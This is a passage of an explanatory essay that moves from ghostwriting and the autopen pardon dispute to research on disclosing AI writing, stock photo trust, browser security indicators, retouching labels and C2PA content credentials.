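An autopen is a machine that reproduces a person's signature with a real pen. In March 2025 Donald Trump declared that Joe Biden's pardons of members of the congressional committee that investigated the January 6 attack were void because an autopen had signed them. The more important point, he said, was that Biden "did not know anything about them". In June he ordered an investigation.

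The legal case against the autopen itself was weak. The Constitution does not say how a president must grant a pardon. In 2005 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel had advised that a president could sign a bill by directing a subordinate to attach the signature, for example by autopen. It did not claim that a president could delegate the decision to sign. Speechwriting follows the same convention, in which someone else may do the writing as long as the principal makes the decisions.

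Biden said that he had made every clemency decision himself and that his staff had used the autopen because there were so many documents. But he and his aides told The New York Times in July 2025 that he had not approved each name in the largest groups. He had set the criteria, and his staff had worked out who met them. Whether that counts as approval depends on how closely the final list followed his criteria.

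The harder problem was establishing what Biden had approved. Schemmel (2026), in *Biden clemency blitz left DOJ scrambling as many commutations bypassed normal vetting*, reports internal emails in which Justice Department officials struggled to interpret and correct grants that had bypassed the Office of the Pardon Attorney. A handwritten signature would not have made those documents clearer. The emails are a reason to ask for a good record of what the principal decided, but they have little bearing on who signs.

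The dispute was too partisan to be good evidence of what the public would accept in a calmer case. Still, it is telling that Trump, who had strong reason to attack the use of an autopen, put more weight on whether Biden knew what was being signed.

### When the ghostwriter is software

For most of its history ghostwriting was expensive, and audiences expected it mainly from people important enough to have staff. Now anyone can have a chatbot write an essay, a condolence note or a public health message almost for free. The old convention could in principle still apply, with a human supplying the ideas, approving the text and answering for it. The ICMJE does not accept a chatbot as an author, because software can't be accountable for a paper. But readers have so far been stricter about AI help than about human help.

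*The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports thirteen experiments in which people who disclosed using AI were trusted less than people who did not. The experiments involved more than 5,000 participants (Ober, 2025, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*). Trust fell by 16% among students who learned that their professor used AI for grading, by 18% among investors when a firm's advertisements disclosed AI use, and by 20% among clients when graphic designers disclosed it.

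Trust in people who disclosed using AI fell even when they said that they had used it only for proofreading or that a person had reviewed the output, although people who use ghostwriters are likewise expected to check and approve the text. Schilke and Reimann attribute the fall to a loss of legitimacy, meaning that people see AI as an improper way to do the job. Trust fell less, but still fell, among participants who liked technology and thought AI was accurate.

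Creative writing shows a similar but milder penalty. Raj, Berg and Seamans, in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, ran sixteen experiments in which 27,491 participants read samples of ChatGPT's writing, such as poems and short stories. The researchers told some participants the truth and others that a human had written the same samples. Ratings were 6.2% lower on average when participants believed that AI was involved, according to the University of Michigan's business school. Participants gave lower ratings largely because they found the work less authentic.

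The penalty for stories may have grown as the novelty wore off. *Art-ificial Intelligence* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2023) reported experiments run within months of ChatGPT's release. Disclosing AI use made no meaningful difference to ratings of short stories, though it lowered ratings of emotional poems written in the first person.

How readers react to AI help depends a good deal on the kind of writing. Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, had 261 people in Japan read texts ranging from encyclopedia entries to apologies. Participants rated each author before and after being told how much of the text AI had written or edited, from none to all. AI had in fact written every text. Ratings fell further when the researchers disclosed more AI involvement, and fell most for personal messages such as apologies, thank-you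 letters and notes to a friend in hospital. One participant doubted the sincerity of an apology after being told that AI had contributed a tenth of it.

Once they knew AI was involved, many participants also criticised the style, complaining in 132 explanations that the text was mechanical or unnatural, although they had just rated the same words. But 38.6% of responses were neutral or favourable, mostly where AI had a small part or the writing was less personal. Asking people to rate the same text before and after disclosure probably encourages them to change their answer, so the study is better evidence of which texts suffer most than of how large the loss would be in ordinary life.

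A speech mainly commits the speaker to a position, and it can do that even if someone else wrote it. An apology is meant to show that the writer took the trouble to think about the person they hurt. A ghostwriter, whether a person or a program, does that thinking for the writer, so much of the objection to AI-written apologies may be an objection to ghostwriting.

### Why writers keep quiet

*The Disclosure Dilemma* (Long, Oyewole and colleagues) compared disclosing AI use up front with having it revealed later. In December 2024, the researchers showed 1,500 American adults four real health posts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency. As far as the researchers knew, people had made the posts. Some participants saw a notice that AI had generated or edited the posts, some saw a notice that it had not, and some saw no notice. A final group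 also saw no notice, but was told at the end that, according to news reports, the CDC had been using AI and had chosen not to disclose it.

| Effect on a seven-point scale | AI notice on the posts | AI use revealed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| How credible the posts seemed | −0.18 | participants had already rated them |
| How trustworthy the CDC seemed | −0.01 | −0.51 |

A notice on the posts made them slightly less believable but barely affected trust in the agency, while being exposed afterwards hurt the agency. Participants who saw the notice also learned a little less. Long and colleagues describe this as 17% less information retained, but their regression implies 17% lower odds of answering a question correctly, which takes about a quarter of a question off the average score of 6.3 out of 8. The notice did not measurably change how many people clicked a link to further information, though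 few people clicked.

These results differ from Schilke and Reimann's, in which the people and firms that disclosed lost trust. Four posts about sore throats and sunburn will hardly change a large agency's reputation, while a stranger may be judged on a cover letter alone. In both sets of experiments, being exposed was worse than disclosing.

A writer who expected to be exposed would therefore disclose. The trouble is that exposure is uncertain and the cost of disclosing is not. Staying silent pays when

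chance of exposure × loss if exposed < loss from disclosing

By Long's figures, an agency that cared only about its own reputation would lose 0.01 points by disclosing and 0.51 if caught, so it would do better to stay silent only if the chance of exposure were below about 2%. If it valued a point of credibility for its posts as much as a point of reputation, it would lose a total of 0.19 by disclosing, and would do better to stay silent if the chance were below about 37%. Someone who needs a single message to work and will never deal with the reader again has even less reason to disclose. The rule therefore predicts more disclosure from newspapers, agencies and journals than from job applicants or people writing dating profiles.

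Readers seldom expose undisclosed AI writing on their own. Long's participants did not suspect AI in the posts that carried no notice. AI-detection software could make exposure more likely, and Schilke and Reimann suggested in an article published by the University of Arizona that the threat of detection can make a strictly enforced disclosure policy work. But Fang and colleagues consider such detectors too unreliable to replace writers' own disclosure, and a false alarm would penalise someone who had concealed nothing.

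Readers' suspicion can hurt honest writers even when no one uses an AI detector. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of Amazon reviews, describes a marketplace where readers can suspect any title because nothing verifies who wrote it. It cites earlier research on the "Replicant Effect", in which people mark down writing they think is AI-generated mainly when they believe they are seeing a mix of human and AI text. A few undisclosed AI books can therefore make readers doubt many others.

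Writers may not feel that they are hiding anything. *Who wrote it?* (2023), from Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich, describes an experiment in which people produced postcards with or without AI help. They felt less ownership of a card the more of it the AI had written, but a number of them still named themselves as the author of text they had not written and did not feel was theirs. Postcards have an obvious place for one name and no custom of crediting help.

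Fang and colleagues asked 727 Americans to imagine being either the reader or the writer of a text made with AI, and to say whether the writer needed to disclose the AI's use. When the writer had let the AI take the lead, people in the writer's role had 79.7% lower odds of saying yes than people in the reader's role. When the writer had a clear plan and steered the AI towards it, readers thought disclosure much less necessary, and the gap between the two roles almost disappeared, based on the study's coefficients. How much effort the writer had put in made no significant difference.

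Readers therefore seem willing to give AI-assisted writing some of the latitude they give speeches, as long as the ideas came from the person whose name is on it. But participants were judging imaginary cases in which the researchers told them exactly how the writer had worked, while real readers have only the finished text and the writer's word for it.

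## Whether overused stock photos taught people to look away

Stock photos are genuine photographs, but unlike ghostwritten text, they aren't made for the person or company that uses them. A visitor to a company's website therefore learns very little about the company from its stock photos.

The stock photo business depends on selling the same picture many times. Tony Stone, a photographer whose mountain scenes were popular with chocolate advertisers, built a library of 20,000 pictures, choosing each one because he expected it to sell repeatedly. Traditional agencies charged several hundred to several thousand dollars a picture, depending on how the buyer would use it. In 1991 a Seattle company, Photodisc, began selling CD-ROMs of "royalty-free" pictures, which buyers could use as often as they liked after paying once. iStockphoto, founded in 2000, gathered pictures over the internet from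 amateurs and professionals. According to *Crowdsourcing Markets*, such libraries charged as little as $1 for a licence, and iStockphoto offered more than 1.7 million images from 36,000 members.

At that price a picture has to suit many buyers. A photographer who spends $500 on a shoot and keeps 50 cents of each $1 licence needs 1,000 sales to break even. A photo of a particular dental practice has one likely buyer, while a photo of a smiling dentist in front of a blank wall might suit thousands. Photographers therefore had good reason to leave out anything that tied a picture to a real place or firm, and to shoot themes such as teamwork and success. Small businesses could pay a dollar for one of these pictures instead of hiring a photographer for a day, so the same photos of handshakes and people in headsets turned up again and again.

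### What a customer learns from the picture

Baradell (2020), in *Too Much Stock Photography on Your Site Can Be a Trust Killer*, criticizes medical companies that put a stock photo of a nurse at the top of their homepage, because any other healthcare company could download the same one. If good and bad clinics are equally likely to use the picture, seeing it should not change a patient's opinion of the clinic.

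A photo of the clinic's own staff in its own building is more informative, because a dubious clinic would find it harder to take. If 40% of established clinics showed such a photo but only 5% of dubious ones did, seeing it would make the odds that a clinic was established eight times higher. Economists call this kind of cue a signal, and it works because honest businesses can produce it more easily than dishonest ones. However, the photo only shows who works at a clinic, not whether they are good at their jobs.

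### What the eye-trackers recorded

Eye-tracking equipment records where a person's gaze pauses on a screen. The best-known eye-tracking work on web pictures comes from the Nielsen Norman Group, a web usability consultancy. In *Eyetracking Web Usability*, Nielsen and Pernice (2010) gave people tasks on real websites and found that on average they looked at only 42% of the images. The ignored images tended to be generic or obvious stock art, cold or overly polished, or unrelated to the page. On the homepage of Adelphia, a cable company, nearly everyone skipped the pictures of happy customers.

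People also skipped pictures that were not stock. Participants looking for a restaurant on New York Magazine's website ignored photos of the famous chefs Anthony Bourdain and Mario Batali. Nielsen and Pernice blamed poor contrast and small size, and thought contrast might be the main factor in whether people look at an image. Because they studied existing websites without altering the images, they could not separate the effect of a stock subject from that of low contrast.

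Whether people looked at photos also depended on their task. People researching a trip to Shanghai ignored small photos on the city pages of Lonely Planet's website, but looked at the same photos, at the same size, after choosing to open the image gallery.

Nielsen returned to the subject in 2010. Netimperative's *Web users ‘ignore generic photos online’* (2010) reports that people mostly ignored large decorative pictures and generic people, but spent a long time looking at pictures of people they knew to be real. A press report reposted in Technoboxes' *Study Shows People Ignore Generic Photos Online* adds that people largely ignored pictures of televisions on Amazon but studied those of bookcases on the furniture retailer Pottery Barn's site.

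The television example counts against the idea that people were looking for authenticity. A photo of a television for sale can be genuine, but one flat screen looks much like another, so shoppers learn little from it. Link-Up Digital's *Being Picture Perfect on the Web* reports Nielsen's advice that photos matter more when the products in a category vary more. Staff portraits may hold attention because visitors learn something from them, namely who they would be dealing with.

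### Why the eye-tracking evidence is limited

The main study was large for its kind, with 300 participants and 1.5 million fixations. But Bowles, in a review of *Eyetracking Web Usability*, points out that its heat maps date from late 2005, it covered only informational websites, and participants seem to have used Internet Explorer 6, an old browser without tabs. Nielsen and Pernice also give figures in the book that are hard to reconcile, putting the typical look at under two-tenths of a second in one passage and at about two seconds in another on pictures of objects. The press report on the 2010 study does not give the number of participants.

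Other studies were smaller. Poynter's *Eyetrack III* followed 46 people reading news websites for an hour each in late 2003, and warned website managers not to assume that their much larger audiences would behave the same way. Ruel's *What Makes Web Images Attractive* reported from a 2006 conference, where Nielsen and Pernice presented early results, that people with a specific task paid little attention to images. It added that images seemed to work best when people were browsing or when the images were closely related to the content.

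*The Impact of Images*, in UXPA Magazine, describes one study that used interviews and eye tracking on financial services websites. Participants often looked at the pictures of people instead of avoiding them, and the pictures made the sites seem friendlier. They may have drawn more attention because the subject was dry.

A picture may affect people even if they barely look at it. List Apart's *Visual Decision Making* objects that Nielsen can't infer that large images have little influence just because people don't pay attention to them. Nash's experiments with doctored photographs give that objection some support, since the pictures changed what people believed even when a note warned that they were fake. A stock photo that nobody studies might still make a website feel more professional.

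### Whether people learned to do it

To show that stock photos taught people to look away, researchers would need to find that avoidance grew as the photos spread. Nobody seems to have surveyed the public about stock photos year after year, as Pew did about spam, and the first eye-tracking studies came too late to provide a baseline.

The timing doesn't favour the idea, because people were already skipping generic pictures before most of the cheap ones existed. When the Nielsen Norman Group was running its tests in late 2005, iStockphoto was only five years old and its library was tiny compared with today's.

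People more likely learned to look away from advertisements than from overused stock photos. Researchers have written about "banner blindness", the habit of ignoring parts of a page that look like advertisements, since 1998. Poynter (2006) reported from the same conference that people spent less than a second on average on display ads, and seemed to tune out anything whose colours or graphics set it apart from the rest of the page. Nielsen and Pernice also list looking like an advertisement among the features that put people off an image. People may have skipped stock photos because the photos resembled ads, whether or not they had seen the same pictures elsewhere.

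### Sellers' own photos of used shoes

Buyers of second-hand goods have a more practical reason to care who took the photo, since they can't inspect the item first. Ma, Mezghani and colleagues (2018), from Cornell Tech and eBay, tested this in *Understanding Image Quality and Trust in Peer-to-Peer Marketplaces*, using mock-ups of three shoe marketplaces. One had good photos taken by sellers, one had bad photos taken by sellers, and one had stock pictures. To choose the sellers' photos, they trained software on people's ratings of pictures from the resale app LetGo, then took the photos it scored in the top and bottom 5%.

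The researchers recruited 333 people online and kept 303 after dropping the fastest and slowest. Each person saw one kind of marketplace and rated it on six questions about trust. People trusted the marketplace with the good sellers' photos most, the one with stock pictures second and the one with the bad sellers' photos least. The differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001), but the paper gives the average scores only in a chart.

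People trusted a dark, badly framed photo of the actual shoes less than a catalogue picture, even though it shows more about that pair, so they were not simply rewarding authenticity. The comparison used seller photos from the extremes of quality, so an ordinary one might score above or below a stock picture. One of the six questions asked whether the photos accurately showed the products' condition, which a catalogue picture of a used shoe can't do, so part of the good seller photos' advantage over stock was built into the scale. Participants judged made-up websites with no money at stake.

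Ma and colleagues used real sales to study photo quality. They compared about 130,000 shoe listings and 32,000 handbag listings on eBay, half of which had sold. Each one-point rise in the software's quality score, which runs on a logarithmic scale, was associated with 17% higher odds of a sale for shoes and 25% for handbags, after allowing for price, views and time on the site. Knowing the score improved predictions of which items would sell by only about 1%. Because the score measures quality, these results can't show how much more buyers would pay for an item pictured in the seller's own photo than in a stock one.

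### Scrolling past sponsored posts

Social media feeds mix advertisements with posts from friends, so ads are harder to avoid by their position on the page. *Blending in or standing out?* (2025) tracked the eyes of 152 regular Instagram users, with an average age of 25, at a German university. They scrolled for up to 1 minute 50 seconds through an imitation feed of 29 posts, of which eight were real advertisements and 21 came from the researchers' families and friends.

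People spent about 7.5 seconds on each sponsored post and 7.8 on each ordinary one. They made fewer fixations on the sponsored posts, 5.0 against 6.5, so they explored the ads less. The ads and the ordinary posts showed different things, so some of the gap may reflect a preference for other people's lives over products.

The researchers then tested whether people moved on faster if they noticed the "sponsored" label or a button such as "shop now" first. They ran 128 tests across different posts and parts of posts, and 24 were significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce about six, so some of the effects are probably real, but more than 80% of the tests found no significant effect. In six of the 31 results that were significant or close to it, people looked at part of the post for longer, often at the profile name, perhaps to work out who had posted it. The label makes some people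 leave some posts, which is a weaker finding than the paper's conclusion that it often triggers immediate disengagement.

In interviews afterwards, people said they recognised ads by how plainly the picture displayed a product (178 mentions), by the label (95) and by the button (77). One said, "If it looks too perfect, I just assume it's an ad and ignore it." A polished look once suggested that a business could afford a good photographer, but for this viewer it had become a reason to scroll on. Others were happy to look at ads that interested them, and some deliberately liked ads to see more offers.

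### Selling the candid look

Five days after Netimperative reported Nielsen's findings, *What Kind of Photos Work on the Web?* (Pickerell, 2010) passed them on to readers of a stock photography newsletter, saying that customers wanted to see a company's real employees and premises. A stock library can't supply those, but it can supply pictures that look less posed.

In March 2013 the stock library Depositphotos launched Clashot, which let people sell photos from their phones, and its competitor Fotolia launched a similar service later that year. Buyers could now license pictures taken on phones, like a friend's holiday photos. Depositphotos has conceded on its blog that pictures of friendly call-centre workers, perfect parents and multicultural meetings can get in the way of a company's message, though it has an interest in persuading readers that better stock photos are the answer.

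A candid style is easy to copy. A licensed phone snapshot of strangers in an office is no better evidence about a firm than a glossy one, but it may hold attention for longer because viewers who have learned to skip glossy pictures don't recognise it as a stock photo. In the Instagram study, one participant who had enjoyed an ad said they had not realised it was advertising. The researchers told marketers that imitating ordinary posts might delay people's recognition of ads, but warned that this could erode trust. Similarly, AI images fooled Roca's quiz players more often when the images looked amateurish.

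### Stock libraries after generative AI

Adobe Stock began accepting AI-generated images in December 2022. By April 2025 it held about 313 million of them, 48% of its images. PetaPixel's *Almost Half of the Images on Adobe Stock Are AI-Generated* (2025) notes that photographers took 20 years to upload as many real photos, and reports that Adobe was imposing upload limits. In early 2025 contributors were adding more than 29 million AI images a month, enough to match all the conventional photographs in the library within a year.

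In *Adobe's AI Tool Is Destroying Its Own Stock Photo Business*, Schonauer (2026) passes on a report that Firefly, Adobe's image generator, was taking business from the company's photo library faster than it had predicted. This shift in what businesses buy suggests that many of them never needed a photograph of anything in particular, but it doesn't show how their customers feel about the generated images.

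In *Photos Improve Website Usability and Credibility*, Nielsen accepts AI images as decoration but insists on a photograph when a website is showing something specific. A company selling sportswear should photograph a real model in the actual clothes but could generate the mountain behind her, while a yoga retreat on that mountain should photograph the mountain. This rule is close to Wheeler and Gleason's concern with the essence of a picture, and it fits what Ma and colleagues found, but it is an expert's opinion that Nielsen did not test on users. A good first test would be to repeat the shoe experiment with a fourth marketplace full of AI-generated pictures.

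AI also makes generic pictures harder to recognise. Someone who finds a firm's "team photo" on five other websites knows that it is stock. But according to Digital Camera World's *How Adobe Stock AI Studio is helping brands build better image libraries* (2026), Adobe Stock's AI Studio, launched in April 2026, lets buyers customise a library picture before they use it. Each buyer can then have a version that appears nowhere else.

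Second-hand buyers stand to lose more. A seller who didn't own the shoes once had to steal someone else's photo of them, and a buyer could catch him by asking for another angle. Now he can generate both pictures, and few buyers are likely to notice, since the people Tan and colleagues tested did no better than guessing on images from the best generator.

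## Padlocks, badges and retouching notices the public was meant to read

A buyer who can't tell a real photo of shoes from a generated one might look for a mark from somebody who has checked the photo. The mark helps only if the buyer notices it, understands it and acts on it. If half of all viewers notice a mark, half of those understand it and half of those act on it, it helps one viewer in eight. Email's sender checks avoid this loss because they run in the background, but web browsers, social networks and advertising regulators have all tried marks that rely on the viewer.

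### What bank customers did without the padlock

For years, browsers showed a padlock beside the address of a website that used HTTPS. The padlock meant that the connection was encrypted, so nobody in between could read or change the traffic, and that the site controlled the domain in the address bar. It didn't show that the site's owner was honest. A criminal who registered a look-alike of a bank's domain could get a certificate for it, the file a browser checks, and his site would show the same padlock as the bank's. Similarly, an email from a look-alike domain can pass DMARC, which checks whether a message is authenticated for the domain in its "From" address.

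The padlock could protect people from a forged page only if they noticed when it was missing. *The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues, 2007) tested this on 67 customers of one bank, who did some online banking in a Harvard classroom. Software on the laptop removed the security signs one at a time, while secretly keeping the connection safe. First it hid the padlock and the "https". Next it replaced the picture each customer had chosen for recognising the bank's real login page with a misspelled maintenance notice. Finally it replaced the password page with a full-page warning that recommended closing the site. Some customers used their own accounts, while others played a doctor with a made-up account.

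| What customers saw | Own account: entered password | Playing a role: entered password |
|---|---|---|
| No padlock or "https" | 27 of 27 | 36 of 36 |
| Chosen picture missing as well | 23 of 25 | 35 of 35 |
| Full-page warning | 8 of 22 | 22 of 35 |

The missing padlock stopped no one from logging in. Nearly all the customers also logged in without their picture, although the bank had repeatedly told them not to. Only the full-page warning stopped many people. It came last, when customers may already have been getting suspicious, so the researchers warn against using the results to rank the three clues. Most of the customers were students, and people took more risks with a pretend account than with their own, which is a reason to be careful with any experiment in which participants have nothing at stake.

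The chosen picture even gave false comfort. One customer said he ignored the browser's warning because he saw the right picture after it. Banks had told customers that they could safely type a password if they saw the picture, but an attacker intercepting the connection between the customer and the bank could fetch and display it.

### The company name in the address bar

Extended-validation certificates were meant to show who ran a site, which the padlock did not. A company paid more and went through days or weeks of checks, and browsers then displayed its legal name next to the web address. A fraudster was not supposed to be able to get a certificate in a bank's name, so the name was more informative than the padlock, provided people used it.

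In *The Web's Identity Crisis* (2019), Thompson, Shelton and colleagues at Google studied the company name that Chrome showed in the address bar for sites with extended validation certificates. For two weeks in January 2019, they hid the name from 1% of Chrome users and compared them with another 1% who could still see it, with millions of people in each group. People who saw the name submitted forms on 43.45% of visits to these sites, compared with 43.49% for those who did not. The two groups were also about equally willing to let the browser fill in their credit card details. People who saw the name clicked on it more often, but few did anything with the panel that opened. On one of the 20 busiest sites, people visited less when the name was hidden (about 14 times each instead of 19), though this could reflect differences in how much the two groups browsed.

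The experiment simulated a perfect copy of a site at a convincing address, so it can't show whether the name helped against clumsier fakes. The researchers also ran surveys in which they changed the country code beside the company name on PayPal's or HSBC's login page, for instance to Russia's. People felt no less comfortable logging in, and no more than 8% of any group mentioned that the code was odd. Even genuine names could be confusing. The budgeting site mint.com, for example, appeared as "Intuit Inc."

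Chrome moved the name into the panel behind the padlock later in 2019, a year after Apple made a similar change to Safari. The Chromium project, which develops Chrome's underlying code, conceded that no single study proved the name useless or beyond repair, but thought the research as a whole counted against it.

### Why Chrome dropped the padlock

The browser padlock, which marked HTTPS connections, stopped helping people tell honest sites from fake ones once both kinds used HTTPS. HTTPS covered 30% to 45% of the pages people opened in Chrome in 2015 and 95% to 99% by about 2020, according to *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025). Google's security team said in 2023 that nearly all phishing sites used it too.

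People went on reading the padlock as an endorsement. *It builds trust with the customers* (von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark, 2022), a Google survey of 1,880 American Chrome users, found that only 11% understood the padlock to mean a secure connection and nothing more. Another 59% knew that it meant a secure connection but also expected something else, such as privacy protection. The remaining 30% did not know that it meant a secure connection. About half of all respondents thought the padlock meant that it was safe to enter data on the site.

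The survey also showed people a mock-up of an unfamiliar online shop. When the page had a padlock, 74% said they would probably go on with their order, compared with 50% when it didn't. Schechter's customers had ignored the missing padlock completely, but they were busy with banking errands. The people in Google's survey were only imagining a purchase and had just been asked to judge whether a shop was secure. Even then, only about a quarter mentioned that the padlock was missing. Among people who mentioned the padlock when it was there, 88% of those who misunderstood it found the shop trustworthy, compared with 75% of those who understood it. Trust based on that misunderstanding helps anyone running a fake shop.

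In September 2023 Chrome replaced the padlock with a neutral icon that opens a site's settings. Help Net Security reported in *Google Chrome will lose the "lock" icon for HTTPS-secured sites* that Google had long planned to stop marking safe sites and mark only unsafe ones. Chrome went further in October 2026, when it began asking permission before opening a public website without encryption. DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) explain in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* that users can miss a "Not Secure" label in the address bar, and it appears only after their data has been exposed.

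Warnings that interrupt people are practical only when the problem is rare. In Google's trial, the typical user saw fewer than one warning a week. In 2015, when more than half of page loads were unencrypted, the same rule would have shown people warnings all day, and they would soon have learned to click through them without reading.

### What a blue tick meant before and after it was for sale

Twitter's blue tick originally meant that the company had confirmed an account belonged to the well-known person or organisation it named. It did not mean that Twitter vouched for what the account posted, though critics, and to some extent Twitter itself, treated it as if it did. *What sets Verified Users apart* (2019) recounts how Twitter suspended verification requests after people accused it of making political extremists seem credible by verifying them.

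Ordinary users were less confused than the row suggests. *Does Being Verified Make You More Credible?* (Vaidya, Votipka and colleagues, 2019) reports two online studies, run a year apart with 748 and 2,041 participants, in which a tick on an unfamiliar account had no significant effect on whether people would share a tweet or act on it. Emily Vraga and Stephanie Edgerly got a similar result for news organisations. Their participants cared more about whether a source shared their politics or seemed unbiased, according to George Mason University's *Verification on Twitter does not signal credibility for consumers, says Mason researcher* (2019).

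People in these experiments may have understood that a real account can post false things, which is how Vaidya and colleagues interpret the results, or they may have paid no attention to the tick. The experiments also tested the tick on something other than its purpose, which was to help people tell a company from an impersonator. That matters most for names they already know.

In November 2022 Twitter, which Elon Musk had just bought, began selling the tick to anyone for about $8 a month. Within days an impostor with a tick posed as the drug company Eli Lilly and announced that insulin was free, and the real company apologised for the confusion. Twitter paused the scheme and relaunched it in December with more checks. In April 2023 it began removing the old ticks from people who had not paid. The symbol looked the same throughout, but it now meant that somebody subscribed rather than that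 Twitter had checked who they were.

Users could not reliably tell from the tick itself that its meaning had changed. A platform that changes what a public mark means has to teach everyone the new meaning, and until people learn it, those who understood the old mark best are most at risk of being misled.

### Retouched bodies

Israel, France and Norway required retouching notices for a different reason, to protect people, especially young women, from comparing themselves with bodies that did not exist. Israel's 2012 law requires a clear notice on advertisements in which editing has made a model look thinner, and it bars underweight models. Since October 2017 France has required the words "photographie retouchée" (retouched photograph) on commercial pictures in which software has made a model's figure slimmer or fuller. The fine is €37,500 and can rise to 30% of the advertisement's cost. Norway's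 rule, in force since July 2022, also covers retouched skin and applies to influencers as well as companies.

A retouching notice is accurate, easy to understand and about the picture itself, but it seems to do little for the people it was meant to help. Marika Tiggemann, a psychologist at Flinders University in Australia, and her colleagues ran several experiments in which women looked at fashion advertisements with or without a disclaimer. The disclaimers generally did not make the women more satisfied with their bodies. In one experiment, women who often compare their looks with other people's felt worse after seeing a detailed notice about what had been altered. A 2020 review by Danthinne, Giorgianni and Rodgers found little support for using such labels to protect body image.

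One reason may be that women already knew what the notice disclosed. As Wheeler and Gleason pointed out, readers expect fashion models to be retouched. A person can still feel bad comparing her own waist with one she knows is fake.

Compliance is difficult to measure because outsiders rarely see the original photograph. Advertisers can also stay within the French rule by hiring thinner models, or by retouching only skin and hair, which it doesn't cover. The law did visibly affect the supply of pictures. On the day it took effect, Getty Images, one of the largest stock libraries, stopped accepting new commercial photographs of models whose body shape had been retouched. That probably did more to change what people saw than a caption would have, and it didn't require anyone to read a notice.

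### The label that did change judgements

A warning about altered news pictures had a much clearer effect. In *This photograph has been altered*, Shen, Kasra and O'Brien (2021) recruited 2,440 people online and showed each one a doctored picture in a mock-up of a web page or social media post. Most also saw a dial called the Picture-O-Meter, which pointed either to "Altered", with a line saying the picture was "fake and manipulated", or to "Un-altered", with a line saying it was original and untouched. The researchers attributed the verdict to experts, software or other people on the internet.

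Doctored pictures labelled "Altered" scored 2.53 for credibility on average, against 3.69 for the same pictures with no label. Falsely labelling them "Un-altered" barely changed the score, which was 3.72. Whether the verdict came from experts, software or strangers made no significant difference overall. The labels' effect also held whether the picture seemed to come from the New York Times or from an unknown person with one retweet.

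The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The no-label group of 157 people came from an earlier study. Among people who rated a picture before and after seeing the "Altered" label, the score fell by 0.83, not 1.16. The researchers also excluded the 13% of label-viewers who could not correctly recall what the dial had shown. That makes sense for testing whether a label works once people take it in, but on a real website some visitors won't notice the labels.

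The credibility score came partly from asking people whether the picture was fake, manipulated or retouched, so someone who had just read that it was "fake and manipulated" could lower the score by repeating the label. Shen and colleagues conclude that people assume news pictures are credible until told otherwise, but that depends on which scale they used. Their chart runs from 1 to 5, while their appendix describes a scale from 1 to 7. If the scale had seven points, people who saw no label gave the picture 3.69, just below the midpoint, so they were already slightly doubtful.

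Still, a fall of about one point is large compared with the effect of the padlock, the company name or the tick, and there are three plausible reasons for it.

Participants had to stay on the screen for 30 seconds, about four times as long as people in the Instagram study spent on a sponsored post. Schechter's results also suggest that making people look matters, since 27 of 57 people stopped at a warning that blocked the page and none stopped when the padlock was missing.

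The label also needed no interpretation. "Altered" is an ordinary word and came with a sentence of explanation, while the padlock was a picture of a lock that stood for encryption. Clear wording is not enough, though, because "photographie retouchée" is just as plain.

The third reason is that participants had to judge whether a picture was credible, and the dial gave them that information directly. People wanted to know about a shop or a claim, but the padlock was evidence only about the connection and the tick only about the account. Retouching notices fit this explanation too. If Tiggemann's participants had rated how far they believed the advertisements, the disclaimers might well have looked effective. But the laws were aimed at how women felt about themselves, which doesn't depend only on what they believe about the picture.

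The experiment can't separate these reasons, because everyone who saw the label had the long look, the plain words and the relevant claim together. Letting people scroll past at their own speed would show how much of the effect came from the enforced 30 seconds, the part a social network is least likely to copy. A share button would also help, because Shen and colleagues measured only what people thought of the pictures, and someone who shares a picture as a joke or to score a political point may not mind that it is fake.

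## How AI-generated media is marked and how often the marks survive

Shen and colleagues could label doctored pictures accurately because they had chosen the pictures themselves. A social network has to work out which of its users' uploads came from AI, and software that guesses from the look of a picture makes mistakes. Alternatively, the AI tool can mark each picture as it makes it, with either a signed record attached to the file or a signal hidden in the picture.

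### How a signed record works

Content Credentials, the signed records, follow an open standard that six companies, including Microsoft, Adobe and the BBC, began developing in 2021. Their organisation, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), now has Google, Meta and OpenAI on its steering committee. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) describes the main steps. Suppose someone asks an AI tool for a picture of a flooded street.

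1. The tool makes the picture and writes a record with its own name, the time and a statement that AI generated the picture.
2. It calculates a hash of the picture, a short code that comes out completely different if anyone changes even one pixel, and adds the hash to the record.
3. It signs the record with a secret key and embeds it in the file.
4. If the user then crops the picture in an editor that supports the standard, the editor adds a second record of the crop, with a new hash and signature, and links it to the first.
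5. A viewer's software recalculates the hash, checks the signatures and looks for the signer on C2PA's list of trusted signers.

The signature serves much the same purpose as a DKIM signature in email. C2PA (2025) notes that the certificates behind it use the same technology as secure websites and signed PDFs.

A forger could write a false record that his picture came from a camera and sign it with his own certificate. Checking software would label the record "valid", because nobody had changed it since he signed it, but not "trusted", because he isn't on the list of trusted signers. A product has to pass C2PA's tests to get onto that list.

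Because the tool does the signing, a credential normally identifies a product and not the person who used it. A publisher that wants its name on a picture adds a second signature with its own certificate. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for the news industry, keeps a list of verified publishers for this purpose. IPTC notes in its *Frequently Asked Questions on C2PA Content Credentials* (2026) that listing a publisher is not a judgement on the quality or truth of what it produces.

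A picture can carry a valid credential and still mislead. A signing camera at Gettysburg would have issued a valid credential for Gardner's photograph of a dead soldier whose body he and O'Sullivan had moved. A signing camera could also sign a photograph of a screen showing an AI image. Many Chrome users took the padlock to mean that an online shop was safe, and viewers could easily misread a credential in the same way.

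A missing credential is stronger evidence that a picture is fake when more genuine pictures carry credentials. Suppose 5% of the pictures in a feed are fake and no fake carries a camera's credential. If 1% of genuine photographs carry one, a picture without one has a 5.05% chance of being fake, so a viewer learns almost nothing from its absence. If 90% carried one, the chance would be about 34%, so most pictures without one would still be genuine.

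### Watermarks and fingerprints

Anyone can remove a credential by taking a screenshot, and many programs accidentally remove it when they save a new copy. IPTC describes this data as "removable by design", because there are legitimate reasons for a lot of software to remove it, and requiring programs to keep it might take control away from users. C2PA therefore lets companies add two backups.

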